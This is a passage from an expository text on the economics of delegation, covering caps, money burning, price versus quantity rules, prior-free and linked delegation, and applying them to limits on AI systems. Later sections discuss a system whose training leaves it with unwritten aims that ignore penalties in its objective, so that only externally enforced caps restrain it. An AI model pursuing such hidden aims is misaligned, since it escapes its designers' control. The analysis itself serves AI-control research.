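To see why, let k be the action with the highest shared value on any list, and let j be the agent's choice in some state. He picks j over k, so V(j) + D(j) ≥ V(k) + D(k). Since V(j) ≤ V(k), D(j) ≥ D(k), and the principal's payoff V(j) − D(j) is at most V(k) − D(k). This holds in every state, so she does at least as well by imposing k. The agent's knowledge concerns only matters on which their interests are opposed, so she gains nothing by letting him use it.

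If instead the distortion of each action is the same in every state and the shared value varies, the agent knows something useful. For example, a firm's equipment operator knows which machine suits the job but ignores the prices. Machines A, B and C cost 1, 3 and 4 whatever the job, but their usefulness depends on which of three equally likely kinds of job the firm has.

| | Value in job 1 | Value in job 2 | Value in job 3 | Price |
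|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Machine B | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Machine C | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With all three machines on the list, the operator picks C for the first job and B for the others, and the firm gains 10/3 on average after paying for the machine. A budget of 1, which permits only A, also gives 10/3, and a budget of 3 gives 8/3. The best list contains A and C but not B, and gives 4. The operator still picks the expensive machine, C, when it is much better, and otherwise picks the cheap one, A. This result assumes that he picks A for the third job, where he values A and C equally. If he picked C, the average would fall to 3.

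A budget is equivalent to a cap here, because it excludes every action whose distortion exceeds some threshold. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that finding the best list in this case is APX-hard, so no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case unless all NP problems have fast solutions. The best list can outperform the best threshold by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely state. If no distortion is positive and the agent's payoffs are never negative, the factor is at most 2. A simple budget may therefore be sensible even when a better list exists, although even in this special case it is guaranteed only half the best list's payoff.

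### When the agent can refuse

In all these models, the principal gives discretion either to use the agent's information or to motivate him to gather it. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a different reason. A proposer offers a menu to someone who can reject all of it and keep the status quo. The proposer wants the same outcome whatever the other party knows, but offers a choice because the proposer does not know which options the other party would accept.

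Suppose a legislature wants to spend 1 on a programme, and a veto by the president would leave spending at 0. The president's ideal level is somewhere between 0 and 1, and she chooses whichever option is closest to it. The legislature can offer any range from a minimum c up to 1, and it cares only about expected spending.

If low ideal levels are more likely, with density 2(1 − v) for an ideal level of v, the president accepts an offer of exactly 1 only a quarter of the time, so expected spending is 0.25. Letting the president choose any level raises expected spending to 0.33, and setting a minimum cannot raise it further. If high ideal levels are more likely, with density 2v, the president accepts an offer of exactly 1 three-quarters of the time. Expected spending is then 0.75, compared with 0.67 under free choice, so the legislature should offer only 1.

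This reverses the ally principle. The president gets full freedom when her views are likely to be far from the legislature's, and none when they are likely to be close. Kartik and colleagues prove that, among interval menus, the vetoer gets less discretion when the distribution of her ideal level shifts towards agreement with the proposer. A more risk-averse proposer gives more discretion, because a wider menu makes a veto less likely.

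## Penalties compared with prohibitions

A delegation set permits some actions and prohibits the rest. An owner could also permit very large stores but discourage the manager from building them, for example by requiring a long application that takes up his time and that nobody reads. Economists call this money burning, which means imposing a burden that benefits nobody on an agent who takes certain actions. A deduction from the manager's pay is different because the owner keeps the money.

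### Costs that benefit nobody

If the paperwork burdened only the manager, the owner could impose 2b worth of tedium for each unit of size, and the manager would build the right store in every state. But a manager who expects that much tedium will want a higher salary to take the job. Amador and Bagwell note that a principal who must make the job acceptable in advance has to compensate the agent for the burning she expects to impose. In their model, each unit burned therefore lowers both the principal's and the agent's payoffs by one unit.

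On this assumption, the best rule often doesn't use money burning. Amador and Bagwell's conditions for an interval depend on κ, the smallest ratio of the curvature of the principal's payoff to that of the agent's. When they allow money burning, they also require that κ not exceed 1, which makes the conditions harder to meet only if the principal's payoff is more sharply curved than the agent's. In the store model the two payoffs are equally curved, so the owner gains nothing from paperwork and the cap of 1 − b remains best.

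Suppose instead that the owner loses A(a − θ)² when the store misses the right size, while the manager still loses (a − θ − b)², with both losses measured in money. For uniform demand, the condition on actions above the cap becomes κ ≥ A/2. Without money burning, κ equals A, so the condition always holds. With money burning, κ is at most 1, so the cap remains best only if A is at most 2. When A is larger, errors hurt the owner so much more than the manager that the owner will waste some money to reduce them.

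For example, let A = 4 and b = 0.2. Under the cap of 0.8, the owner now loses 0.117, four times as much as before. She could instead let the manager build up to 0.6 freely and require paperwork that burdens him by 0.4 for each unit above that. When demand is above 0.6, the paperwork exactly offsets his bias and he builds the right size. When demand is between 0.4 and 0.6, he stops at 0.6, and when it is below 0.4, he overbuilds by 0.2 as usual. Misfit loses her 0.064 from demand below 0.4 and 0.011 from demand between 0.4 and 0.6, and the paperwork wastes 0.032 on average, so she loses 0.107 in total. With A = 1, she would lose 0.051 under this scheme and 0.029 under the cap.

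Amador and Bagwell (2020), in *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, give general sufficient conditions for the best contract to include money burning. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, also find that money burning can be part of the best contract, in some cases even when the principal can make payments that depend on the action. Their leading example is bureaucratic procedure at work.

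Random decisions are a poor substitute here. Their variance also works like a fine, but McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) stress in *Prior-Free Delegation* that it lowers the principal's payoff too. When A = 4, any variance lowers the owner's payoff by four times as much as the manager's, which removes the advantage that paperwork had.

A trade agreement could also require governments to go through wasteful procedures, a form of money burning, before they set certain tariffs. Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which the best agreement caps tariffs and includes no such procedures. They also consider payments between governments that lose some of their value in transfer. A tariff cap is still best if enough value is lost, but governments can improve on it if the payments are efficient enough.

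Even where money burning would work, another tool may waste less. *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) studies a buyer whose supplier privately knows his costs. After he reports them, the buyer privately receives some evidence about whether he told the truth, and she is tempted to misreport it in order to pay less. If she had to destroy whatever she saved, she would have no reason to lie. Burning money could therefore secure the ideal output and leave the supplier no excess profit. Yet under fairly weak conditions it is too wasteful, because the buyer can keep herself honest by taking more output whenever she pays more. Money burning becomes attractive when she has to fix the quantity before the evidence arrives.

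### Prices against quantities

Regulators face a similar choice between charging for an activity and fixing its amount. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) compares pollution taxes with emission standards when the regulator is unsure what it costs a firm to clean up. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result from either. Under uncertainty, both usually turn out to be wrong. A standard makes the firm clean up by the same amount whatever the cost, while a tax lets it respond to its costs, perhaps by too much. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) restates the resulting rule. A price is better if the marginal benefit of the activity changes more slowly with its amount than the marginal cost does, and a quantity is better if the reverse holds. Weitzman's example favoring a quantity is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering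 airlines a price per flight would get the flights from whoever could supply them most cheaply, but too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless. Weitzman's quantity is a single fixed amount, so in delegation terms he compares a penalty with no delegation. A cap falls between the two because the agent can respond to what he knows up to the limit.

### Writing the penalty into the agent's objective

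The designer of an AI system writes part of the system's objective, and can therefore impose a penalty without taking money from anyone. If the system has the manager's preferences, subtracting 2b·a from its objective makes it choose the designer's favourite action in every state, just as deducting the same amount from the manager's pay worked on him.

Unlike the manager, the system needs no compensation for the penalty, and the penalty uses up no resources because it is only a term in the calculation that ranks actions. A cap is therefore unnecessary if the designer knows the bias and the system maximises the objective as written. With b = 0.2, the best cap loses 0.029 and the penalty loses nothing. The penalty works just as well when b is above 1/2, where an owner who could only forbid actions would do best to ignore the agent's information.

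The penalty also works however likely the different states are. In the exponential example with a bias of 0.2, where every cap did harm, a penalty of 0.4·a reduces the loss to zero. An inexact penalty can still help. If the designer thinks the bias is 0.3 and subtracts 0.6·a, every action is 0.1 too low and the loss is 0.010, a quarter of the loss under full discretion.

If the bias varies with the state in a known way, the designer can use a curved penalty. Let the bias in state θ be b(θ), and let the penalty P(a) rise at the rate 2b(a). The system then chooses a = θ, provided that its favourite action, θ + b(θ), always rises with the state. The cautious manager, who wanted a store of 1/3 in the weakest market and 2/3 in the strongest, is a case of this kind. Even the best menu of sizes for him lost 0.021. For an AI system with the same preferences, the designer could subtract

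P(a) = (2/3)·a(1 − a),

which is largest for middling sizes. This pushes the system outwards by exactly as much as its caution holds it back, and the loss is zero.

### A bias of 0 or 0.4

A designer who doesn't know the bias cannot cancel it exactly. Suppose the bias is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, the system's action again stands for a store size, and demand is uniform between 0 and 1. The losses below follow from the model by direct calculation.

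Under full discretion, the designer loses nothing if the system is unbiased and 0.4² = 0.160 if it is biased, so the expected loss is 0.080.

With a linear penalty of k·a, the system chooses k/2 less than it otherwise would. The expected loss is

½(k/2)² + ½(0.4 − k/2)²,

which is smallest when k = 0.4. The unbiased system then builds 0.2 too small in every state and the biased one 0.2 too large, so the loss is 0.040 either way. (A size below 0 on this scale is still a real store, only smaller than even the weakest market justifies.)

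With a cap of c, the unbiased system builds the right size up to c and loses (1 − c)³/3. The biased system's loss comes from the formula for a known bias, with b = 0.4. The average of the two is

(1 − c)³/3 + ½[0.16(c − 0.4) + 0.064/3].

Its slope is 0.08 − (1 − c)², so the best cap is 1 − √0.08, or about 0.72, and the expected loss is 0.044.

The designer can also combine a penalty with prohibitions. After a penalty of 0.4·a, the system behaves as if its bias were either −0.2 or 0.2. The best cap for a bias of 0.2 is 0.8, and by symmetry the best floor for a bias of −0.2 is 0.2. The cap doesn't affect the unbiased system, which now never chooses more than 0.8, and the floor doesn't affect the biased one, which never chooses less than 0.2. With the interval [0.2, 0.8], the loss is 0.2² − (4/3)·0.2³ = 0.029 whether or not the system is biased.

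A penalty that rises in steps, like income tax brackets, does better still. Suppose the designer sets no penalty on size up to 0.28, a penalty of 0.4 per unit between 0.28 and 0.72, and 0.8 per unit above that. Then the small stores that only an unbiased system would choose aren't penalized, while the top rate fully corrects for the bias on the very large stores that only a biased system would choose. The expected loss is 0.025.

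| Rule | Loss if bias is 0 | Loss if bias is 0.4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Cap of 0.72 | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| Penalty of 0.4·a | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Penalty of 0.4·a with interval [0.2, 0.8] | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Penalty in steps | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

No other penalty or prohibition that depends only on size can reduce the expected loss further. A system that would like to build 0.7 may be unbiased in a market of 0.7 or biased in a market of 0.3. Both versions rank sizes the same way, so they respond identically to any such rule. The designer does best by steering both to 0.5, which is wrong by 0.2 in either case. This ambiguity arises whenever the system's preferred size is between 0.4 and 1, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and it alone accounts for 0.024 of the loss.

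The cap and the linear penalty have nearly the same expected loss, but the penalty changes the action in every state. This helps when the system has a known bias, because the penalty shrinks the stores in weak markets, which a cap leaves too large. It is a drawback when the system may be unbiased. The unbiased system loses 0.040 under the penalty but only 0.008 under the cap, which does not constrain it in markets below 0.72.

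The choice between the two therefore depends on how likely the bias is. If only one system in ten had the bias of 0.4, the designer would reduce the linear penalty to 0.08·a and raise the cap to about 0.87. The designer would then lose 0.014 with the penalty and 0.010 with the cap. In this example, the cap is better than the linear penalty when the probability of bias is below 4/9.

### When the penalty does not work as written

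These calculations assume that the designer knows how strongly the system responds to a penalty. Let the bias be 0.2 for certain, and let the designer subtract 0.4·a. Suppose, however, that the system gives errors in size a weight of λ relative to the penalty, so that it minimises

λ(a − θ − 0.2)² + 0.4a.

The system then chooses a = θ + 0.2 − 0.2/λ, which equals the ideal choice, θ, only if λ = 1. If λ is 10, the penalty has little effect, and the loss is 0.032, compared with 0.040 without a penalty. If λ is 1/3, the system builds 0.4 too small in every state, and the loss is 0.160, four times the loss without a penalty.

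Under a cap of 0.8, the loss is 0.029 for every value of λ, because the cap removes options and the system takes the nearest one left, however much weight it puts on size. The penalty has the smaller loss only if λ is between about 0.54 and 7.

A more serious failure occurs if training leaves the system with an aim that the designer never wrote into its objective. Subtracting 2b·a from the written objective then has no more effect than docking the pay of a manager who doesn't care about money, and the system goes on choosing θ + b. A cap enforced from outside the system still excludes every action above it. Suppose the system wants the largest store it can get, whatever the demand. A cap of 0.8 holds it to 0.8 in every market, for an expected loss of 0.173. That is about twice the loss from fixing the size at 0.5, so the system is of no use to the designer, but the cap still limits the overbuilding.

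A cap has this advantage only if it is enforced from outside the system. If the designer instead writes the ban into the objective as an enormous penalty on sizes above 0.8, a system with other aims will ignore that penalty too.

A penalty also requires finer measurement than a prohibition. Weitzman observes that a price may start at a disadvantage if an activity is hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to check against a given level. In his example of open-pit mining, an inspector can hardly record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but can easily check whether the mine has adopted a required technology. A designer who wanted to penalize an AI system for each unit of its effect on the world would face the same difficulty.

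Firms could in principle steer their divisions by charging internal prices, but they seldom did so when Weitzman was writing. He reports that Ford and General Motors had tried limited schemes of this kind about a decade earlier and then returned to more traditional planning.

An enforced interval limits the loss if a penalty fails. In the two-bias example, combining a penalty of 0.4·a with the interval [0.2, 0.8] gives an expected loss of 0.029. If the system ignores the penalty but cannot leave the interval, the loss rises to 0.047, close to the 0.044 of the best cap alone. The stepped penalty has no interval behind it, so its expected loss rises from 0.025 to 0.080 if the system ignores it. A designer who puts the chance of this failure above roughly one in nine should choose the penalty with the interval, even though its loss is slightly larger when the penalty works.

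## When the principal does not know the bias or the odds

An owner can apply the averaging rule only if she knows the manager's bias and how often each level of demand occurs. If her firm is entering a new country, she may know neither. Not knowing the odds calls for a very different rule from not knowing the bias.

### Judging a limit by its worst case

Suppose the owner knows that demand lies between 0 and 1 and that the manager wants every store too large by b, but she does not know which levels of demand are likely. She cannot calculate an expected loss, but she can work out the state in which she would do worst under any delegation set. Worst-case regret is her largest loss, over all possible states, compared with what a fully informed principal would have got.

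In the store model, a fully informed owner would lose nothing, so the actual owner's regret in each state equals her loss, (a − θ)². Regret and loss differ in other problems, such as one by Guo and Shmaya (2023) that McGovern and colleagues mention, in which the principal does not know which projects are available to the agent. If only poor projects are available, she will do badly, but so would a fully informed principal, so she has no regret.

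He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, show that no fixed delegation set can bring worst-case regret below b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller, where b is the manager's bias. Full discretion achieves b², and fixing the store's size at 0.5 achieves 1/4. The owner therefore minimizes worst-case regret by giving full discretion if the bias is at most 1/2, and by fixing the size if it is larger. With uniform demand, a cap was better than both for every bias below 1/2, but it never has lower worst-case regret than both.

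The proof starts from the manager's favourite size, which runs from b when demand is 0 to 1 + b when demand is 1. If the delegation set contains any size x in that range, he builds it when demand is x − b, because it is exactly what he wants, and the owner loses b². If the set contains no size in that range but his choice still varies with demand, then at some level of demand he builds a store larger than 1 + b, which is more than b too large even for the strongest market. The owner can therefore avoid errors of b or more only by making him build the same size whatever the demand, and even the best single size can be wrong by 1/2.

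With a bias of 0.2, the cap of 0.8 has a worst-case regret of 0.04, and so does every higher cap. The cap therefore does no harm by this standard, but the owner has no reason to prefer one of these caps to another until she knows something about the odds.

### Drawing the delegation set at random

The owner can do better by choosing the delegation set partly at random. In an example from He and colleagues, the bias is 1/2, and both full discretion and a fixed size have a worst-case regret of 1/4. The owner draws one of two lists before she learns anything about demand. With probability 1/3 the list contains only a store of size 1/4, and with probability 2/3 it contains every size from 1/2 to 1. The manager sees the list and picks from it.

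| Demand | Loss with the single small store | Loss with the range from 1/2 to 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

At every other level of demand the expected loss is lower, so the worst-case regret is 3/16. Mixing the two lists lowers the worst-case regret because the small store does badly only in strong markets, while the range does badly only in weak and middling ones, where the manager gets what he wants.

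This requires demand to be independent of the draw. If a competitor could see the list first and then steer the firm towards the worst market for that list, each list would have to be judged by its own worst case, and no draw could improve on 1/4. The owner also has to abide by the result. If she draws the single small store, she faces a possible loss of 9/16 and may well want to draw again.

The best random rule has a more elaborate form. Every list contains the same fairly small store, which He and colleagues call the default. Its size is

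a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

No list contains a size between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Some lists also offer a range of sizes above this gap, and the owner draws both ends of the range at random. Her worst-case regret is a₀².

With a bias of 1/2, the default is 0.408, the gap runs from 0.408 to 0.592, and the worst-case regret is 0.1665. In the construction for this bias, the manager can choose only the default in about 46 per cent of draws. In another 43 per cent, he can also choose any size from a random floor up to 1. In the remaining 11 per cent, the only addition is a single store larger than 1, which is too big for any market. He takes that store over the default only if demand is strong enough. If its size is 1.3, for instance, demand must exceed 0.354.

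The gap keeps the manager choosing the default when demand is 0. He wants a store of 0.5 in that case, and every size inside the gap is closer to 0.5 than the default is. If a list included one of those sizes, he would build it in the weakest market, where the owner's loss is already at its maximum.

The formula for a₀ comes from treating randomness as a fine, as in the earlier discussion of coin tosses. Let μ(θ) be the average size the rule produces when demand is θ, and τ(θ) the variance around it. The owner's expected loss is (μ − θ)² + τ. If the average rises with demand but stays below what the manager wants, he is tempted to act as though demand were higher. To remove the temptation the variance has to rise too, at the rate

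τ′ = 2(θ + b − μ)μ′.

Putting this into the owner's loss, the loss changes with demand at the rate 2bμ′ − 2(μ − θ). The best rule keeps it constant over the range where the average responds to demand. If the loss dipped anywhere in that range, the owner could let the average rise faster there and start from a smaller store in the weakest market. Setting the rate to zero gives

μ′ = (μ − θ)/b.

The response stops when demand reaches 1 − b. A manager facing that demand wants a store of size 1, as does an owner facing demand of 1, so they rank any two lotteries the same way. The manager must like his own lottery at least as much as the one meant for demand of 1. The owner facing demand of 1 therefore does too, and gains nothing by treating stronger markets differently. The average for all markets with demand between 1 − b and 1 is the midpoint of that range, 1 − b/2. Solving the equation backwards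 from there to θ = 0 gives a₀. The size in the weakest market is certain, so the owner's loss there is a₀².

| Bias | Worst-case regret, best fixed set | Worst-case regret, best random rule | Default size | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0393 | 0.198 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0815 | 0.285 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.1263 | 0.355 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 | 0.408 | 0.184 |
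| 0.7 | 0.2500 | 0.2228 | 0.472 | 0.456 |

Randomising helps most when the bias is near 1/2, where full discretion and a fixed size are equally bad. It cuts worst-case regret by less than 2 per cent when the bias is 0.2.

He and colleagues show that the owner could run the same rule in stages. She announces the minimum of a possible range, and the manager either accepts the default or applies for more. Applications succeed with a fixed probability, and a successful manager chooses freely within the range. They compare this with firms that make large projects pass a series of reviews before releasing large sums, and suggest that it might explain why capital spending clusters at low and high levels with little in between. The comparison is only suggestive, because economists usually explain the same pattern by the cost of adjusting the scale of a plant, and real review boards do not claim to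 approve projects at random.

### The price of caution

Guarding against the worst case increases the average loss when the worst case does not occur. If demand is uniform and the bias is 0.2, the best random rule loses 0.038 on average, while the ordinary cap of 0.8 loses 0.029. The random rule lowers worst-case regret only from 0.0400 to 0.0393, which is too little to justify the extra loss for anyone who thinks demand is even roughly uniform. With a bias of 1/2, the random rule lowers worst-case regret much more, from 0.25 to 0.1665, but its average loss under uniform demand is 0.146, compared with 0.083 for a fixed store of 0.5.

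When the bias b is 1/2, the most damaging odds put demand at exactly 0 in 18 per cent of towns and at exactly 1 in 30 per cent. In the rest, demand lies between 0 and 1/2, and higher demand is progressively rarer. For any threshold θ up to 1/2, average demand among towns above it is θ + b, which is the size the manager wants at the threshold. By the averaging rule, the owner is then indifferent among the caps that start to bind at these thresholds. An owner who finds such a market implausible probably knows more about the odds than the model assumes.

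Even a little knowledge can change the form of the rule. Hu and Li (2023) and Jia (2026), both cited by He and colleagues, study principals who know the average state but not the rest of the distribution. For these principals, the best rule is an interval, or a random choice among intervals, with no gap.

### When the owner knows only a bound on the bias

The owner may also be unsure of the bias. He et al. prove that if she knows only that it lies between 0 and b, she should use the random rule designed for a bias of exactly b, even if the bias may be related to demand in some unknown way.

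This follows from a comparison that holds for any delegation set. Let x be the store that a manager with a smaller bias b̃ would choose, and y the store he would choose with the full bias b. Then x is no larger than y. Because the less biased manager could have chosen y and did not,

(x − θ − b̃)² ≤ (y − θ − b̃)².

Expanding both sides shows that (y − θ)² exceeds (x − θ)² by at least 2b̃(y − x), which is never negative. A smaller bias therefore does not increase the owner's loss in any state, so the owner should always plan for the most biased manager.

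The rule can cause an unnecessary loss if the manager turns out to have no bias. Suppose the bound is 1/2. In the weakest market he would like to build a store of size 0, but the smallest size on any list is 0.408. The owner loses 0.1665 in that market, whereas she would lose nothing under full discretion.

A penalty in the agent's objective gives a better guarantee if it works as written. If a designer subtracts b·a from the objective of an AI system whose bias is between 0 and b, the system's action is wrong by at most b/2 in either direction. When b is 1/2, the worst-case regret is 0.0625. Both results depend on having a bound on the bias, and a designer who fears that a system may be hostile does not have one.

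### When the bias changes with demand

*Delegation without Priors* merges two projects, one of which was *Prior-Free Delegation* by McGovern, Napp and Zheng. All three also co-wrote the merged paper, and they and their coauthors say it subsumes both projects. But it leaves out the earlier paper's results on agents who want too much in some states and too little in others, and on several decisions at once.

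Both papers cover a bias that grows with demand. McGovern and colleagues find that the best rule then has up to three regions. In weak markets the manager gets what he wants, in middling markets the rule uses randomness to restrain him, and in the strongest markets he faces the same lottery whatever demand is. The paper by He and colleagues shows that when disagreement in weak markets is small enough, the owner can implement this rule with just a random cap.

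In an example that He and colleagues plot, the manager wants a store of size 0.1 + 1.5θ, which is 0.1 too large in the weakest market and 0.6 too large in the strongest. Their formulas imply that the owner should always permit sizes from 0.1 to 0.6 and choose the cap at random. The cap is 0.6 with probability one third, 1 with probability one third, and otherwise uniformly distributed between the two. Her worst-case regret is then 0.071.

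A fixed cap also does reasonably well here, and the best cap is 0.7. The manager first reaches it when demand is 0.4, where his store is 0.3 too large. When demand is 1, the store is 0.3 too small. Worst-case regret is therefore 0.09, compared with 0.16 for a cap of 1 and 0.25 for a single size. So having to choose only between full discretion and none is a result of assuming a constant bias. When the bias grows, a cap can stop the manager before the bias gets large.

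The cautious manager, whose stores vary too little with demand, agrees with the owner only when demand is 1/2. McGovern and colleagues' method solves the problem separately on each side of this point and then joins the two solutions. For this manager, it gives a rule whose average store size rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8. The size is certain at both ends and most random in the middle, where its standard deviation is 0.2. Under this rule, the owner's expected loss is 0.04 in every market. The worst-case regret is 0.0625 for the menu of 0.25 and 0.75, which was best under uniform demand, and 0.111 for full discretion.

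The owner uses a gamble at the one level of demand where both parties want the same store because the cautious manager would also choose a guaranteed store of 0.5 in markets where the owner wants something larger or smaller. The randomness makes the middle option less attractive to him and moves his choices towards larger or smaller stores.

### Many decisions and an agent with unknown tastes

Suppose instead that the owner has many towns to deal with and knows how demand is distributed, but has little idea what the manager wants. He may like large stores or small ones, or prefer to make them all much the same. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for the rule that gives the principal the highest payoff against the worst agent she might face. Under the solutions, every type of agent behaves as if he had the principal's preferences, which is where the paper gets its title.

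The simplest case assumes only that everyone prefers to put the larger of any two stores in the stronger market. The owner fixes the store sizes in advance, asks the manager to rank the towns by demand, and assigns the larger stores to the higher-ranked towns. A strict grading curve works the same way, since a teacher decides who gets the top grades but not how many there are.

With two towns and uniform demand, the best sizes are 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose demand is 0.3 in one town and 0.8 in the other, and the manager wants every store too large by b. If he puts the smaller store in the weaker town, he loses

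(1/3 − 0.3 − b)² + (2/3 − 0.8 − b)².

Swapping the stores raises the manager's loss by 2 × (2/3 − 1/3) × (0.8 − 0.3), or 1/3, whatever his bias, because the bias cancels out. A manager who wants every store far too large gains nothing by lying about which store should be larger, because the same two sizes will be built whatever he says.

An earlier draft, Frankel (2011), also titled *Aligned Delegation*, works out the general case of N towns with independent, uniform demand. The town ranked jth from the bottom gets a store of size j/(N + 1), and the owner's average loss is 1/(6(N + 1)) per store. For a manager known to have a bias of 0.2, the average loss under the ordinary cap is 0.029 per store, so ranking does better with five or more towns. With many towns, ranking is nearly perfect because a town's rank almost determines its demand.

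If the owner knows that the manager's bias is the same for every store, but not its size or direction, she can allow him more freedom. Frankel shows that she should fix only the total size of all the stores and let him divide it among them. As in the earlier example of 100 towns with a cap on total store size, a constant bias does not affect how he divides the total, and with N stores the owner loses only 1/(12N) per store.

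| Towns | Loss per store with ranking | Loss per store with a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 |

The fixed total is riskier than ranking if she has misjudged the manager. With two towns and a manager who exaggerates the differences between them threefold, she loses 0.208 per store under a fixed total, more than twice what she would lose by ignoring him, and 0.056 under ranking. For a manager who might exaggerate or understate differences by an unknown factor, Frankel proposes fixing both the average and the variance of the store sizes and leaving the rest to him.

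The reason to fix the sizes so rigidly is less obvious when the owner knows only that the manager prefers larger stores in stronger markets. Suppose she let him choose between two pairs, 1/3 and 2/3 or 1/2 and 1, hoping he would take the second when both towns were strong. A manager who cared overwhelmingly about size would take the second pair every time. Frankel proves that under any rule, if the agent's tastes may be extreme enough, there is some type of agent whose mix of actions, in the limit, does not depend on the states. The principal gains nothing by giving that agent flexibility about the mix, so she might as well choose it herself.

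### Quotas when the decisions come one at a time

A manager who must build in each town before studying the next cannot rank the towns. The owner can instead give him a quota, a list of sizes that he must use once each.

With two towns and uniform demand again, the manager, whatever his constant bias, uses the larger size first if demand in the first town is above 1/2, the average he expects in the second. The smaller store therefore goes to the first town half the time, when demand there averages 0.25, and to the second town the other half, when demand there averages 0.5. The best size for it is the average of these, 0.375, and by symmetry the larger one should be 0.625. The owner loses 0.068 per store, compared with 0.083 if she decides alone. This is still more than the 0.056 she loses with ranking, because the second town gets whichever size is left.

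Agreement is harder to secure here because the two parties must also rank a market they have seen against one they have not. Frankel gives an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and two actions, low and high, each to be used once. Both parties want the low action in state 0 and the high one in state 1. In state 1/2, the principal gets 9 from the low action and nothing from the high one, and the agent's payoffs are the reverse. If the first state is 1/2, the principal would use the low action and expect 12.3 in total, compared with 6.3 if she saved it. The agent has the same expected totals with the actions reversed, so he would use the high one. With squared losses, this conflict disappears because both parties judge an unseen market by its average demand.

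### Caps on a weighted total

The fixed total relies on the bias being the same everywhere. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, considers caps that cover several decisions at once. When the agent's biases are constant, the best rule may be a ceiling on a weighted average of his actions.

The weights matter when the biases differ. Suppose the manager wants stores to be 0.3 too large in cities and 0.1 too large in small towns, and there are equally many of each. If the owner caps the simple total, he cuts every store by the same amount. Even with thousands of stores, city stores end up 0.1 too large and town stores 0.1 too small, and the owner loses 0.01 per store. If instead each unit of size in a city counts three times as much toward the cap, the manager cuts city stores by three times as much as town stores. With many stores, he then cuts by about 0.3 in cities and 0.1 in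 towns, which leaves almost no error. To choose the weights, the owner needs to know only that the city bias is three times the town bias, so the same weights would work for biases of 0.6 and 0.2.

### Errors from small numbers and wrong quotas

The number of decisions needed depends on how far actual demand is likely to stray from the quota. Suppose each town is strong or weak with equal probability, independently of the others, and the owner requires the manager to build large stores in exactly half of them. With 10 towns, on average 12 per cent get the wrong kind of store, only because the numbers of strong and weak towns are rarely equal. With 100 towns, the figure is 4 per cent. The owner needs four times as many towns to halve the error.

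Adding more towns does not remove the error caused by a wrong quota. If 60 per cent of towns are actually strong, a rule that allows large stores in half of them will give about one town in ten the wrong store, however many towns there are. Ball and Kattwinkel (2026), whose results McGovern and colleagues summarise, put bounds on both kinds of error for independent decisions. They also show that no other way of linking the decisions gives a better guarantee than quotas.

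### Why linking does not help when the odds are unknown

An owner who does not know the odds cannot write a sensible quota, and the losses from a bad one are large. If every town has demand of 1, the earlier cap of 50 on the total size of 100 stores forces the manager to build 0.5 everywhere, and the owner loses 0.25 per store. Under full discretion, with a bias of 0.2, she would have lost 0.04 per store.

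McGovern and colleagues prove that no rule for the 100 towns can do better than treating each town separately, even if it uses the manager's reports on all of them to learn about the odds. The owner in their model knows neither the odds in each town nor how demand in one town is related to demand in another. All the towns may therefore have the same demand, in which case a hundred reports contain no more information than one. Any rule for the 100 towns is then equivalent to a lottery for a single town. For example, building a 0.3 store in forty towns and a 0.7 store in sixty gives both parties the same average payoff as one town with a 40 per cent chance of a 0.3 store and a 60 per cent chance of a 0.7 store. For a bias of 0.2, the best such lottery has a worst-case regret of 0.0393, so that is also the lowest regret per store the owner can guarantee across all 100.

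A quota lets the manager decide where large stores go but not how many there are. This suits an owner who knows how many large stores she needs and distrusts his taste for them. If she doesn't know how many she needs, a quota keeps her from using what he knows about the number, which is the information she most wants from him.

Independence between the towns matters as much as the odds within each one. Suppose the owner is right that demand in each town is uniformly distributed, but wrong that the towns are independent. If demand is always the same in all 100, ranking them assigns sizes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 to towns that all need the same size of store. She loses an average of 0.165 per store, about twice what she would lose by building every store at size 0.5.

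Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), as McGovern and colleagues describe their work, study a principal who delegates several decisions. She knows which actions the agent would like best in each state but not exactly how he ranks the others. For example, she may not know whether he would rather give up size in one town or in another. Under their restrictions on his preferences, the best delegation set is convex, the counterpart of an interval for several decisions. This holds even if she also does not know the odds.

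The result that linking gains nothing also requires the manager's bias to be the same in every town, or to differ only in ways that amount to relabelling demand and rescaling the stores. For example, the bias may run upwards in one town and downwards by the same amount in another. But if it is 0.1 in one town and 0.3 in the other, there may be no single pattern of demand that is worst for both, and McGovern and colleagues leave open whether a rule that links the two could then do better.

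## Limits on an AI's impact as a delegation set

The owner can cap the size of a store in square metres. An AI system that writes software, moves objects and sends messages takes many kinds of action, so a designer who wants to cap them needs a common scale. An impact measure is meant to provide one by giving each action or plan a number for how much it changes the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Designers hope that disasters of every kind will get large numbers, so that they do not have to list them in advance.

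### Two ways to measure impact

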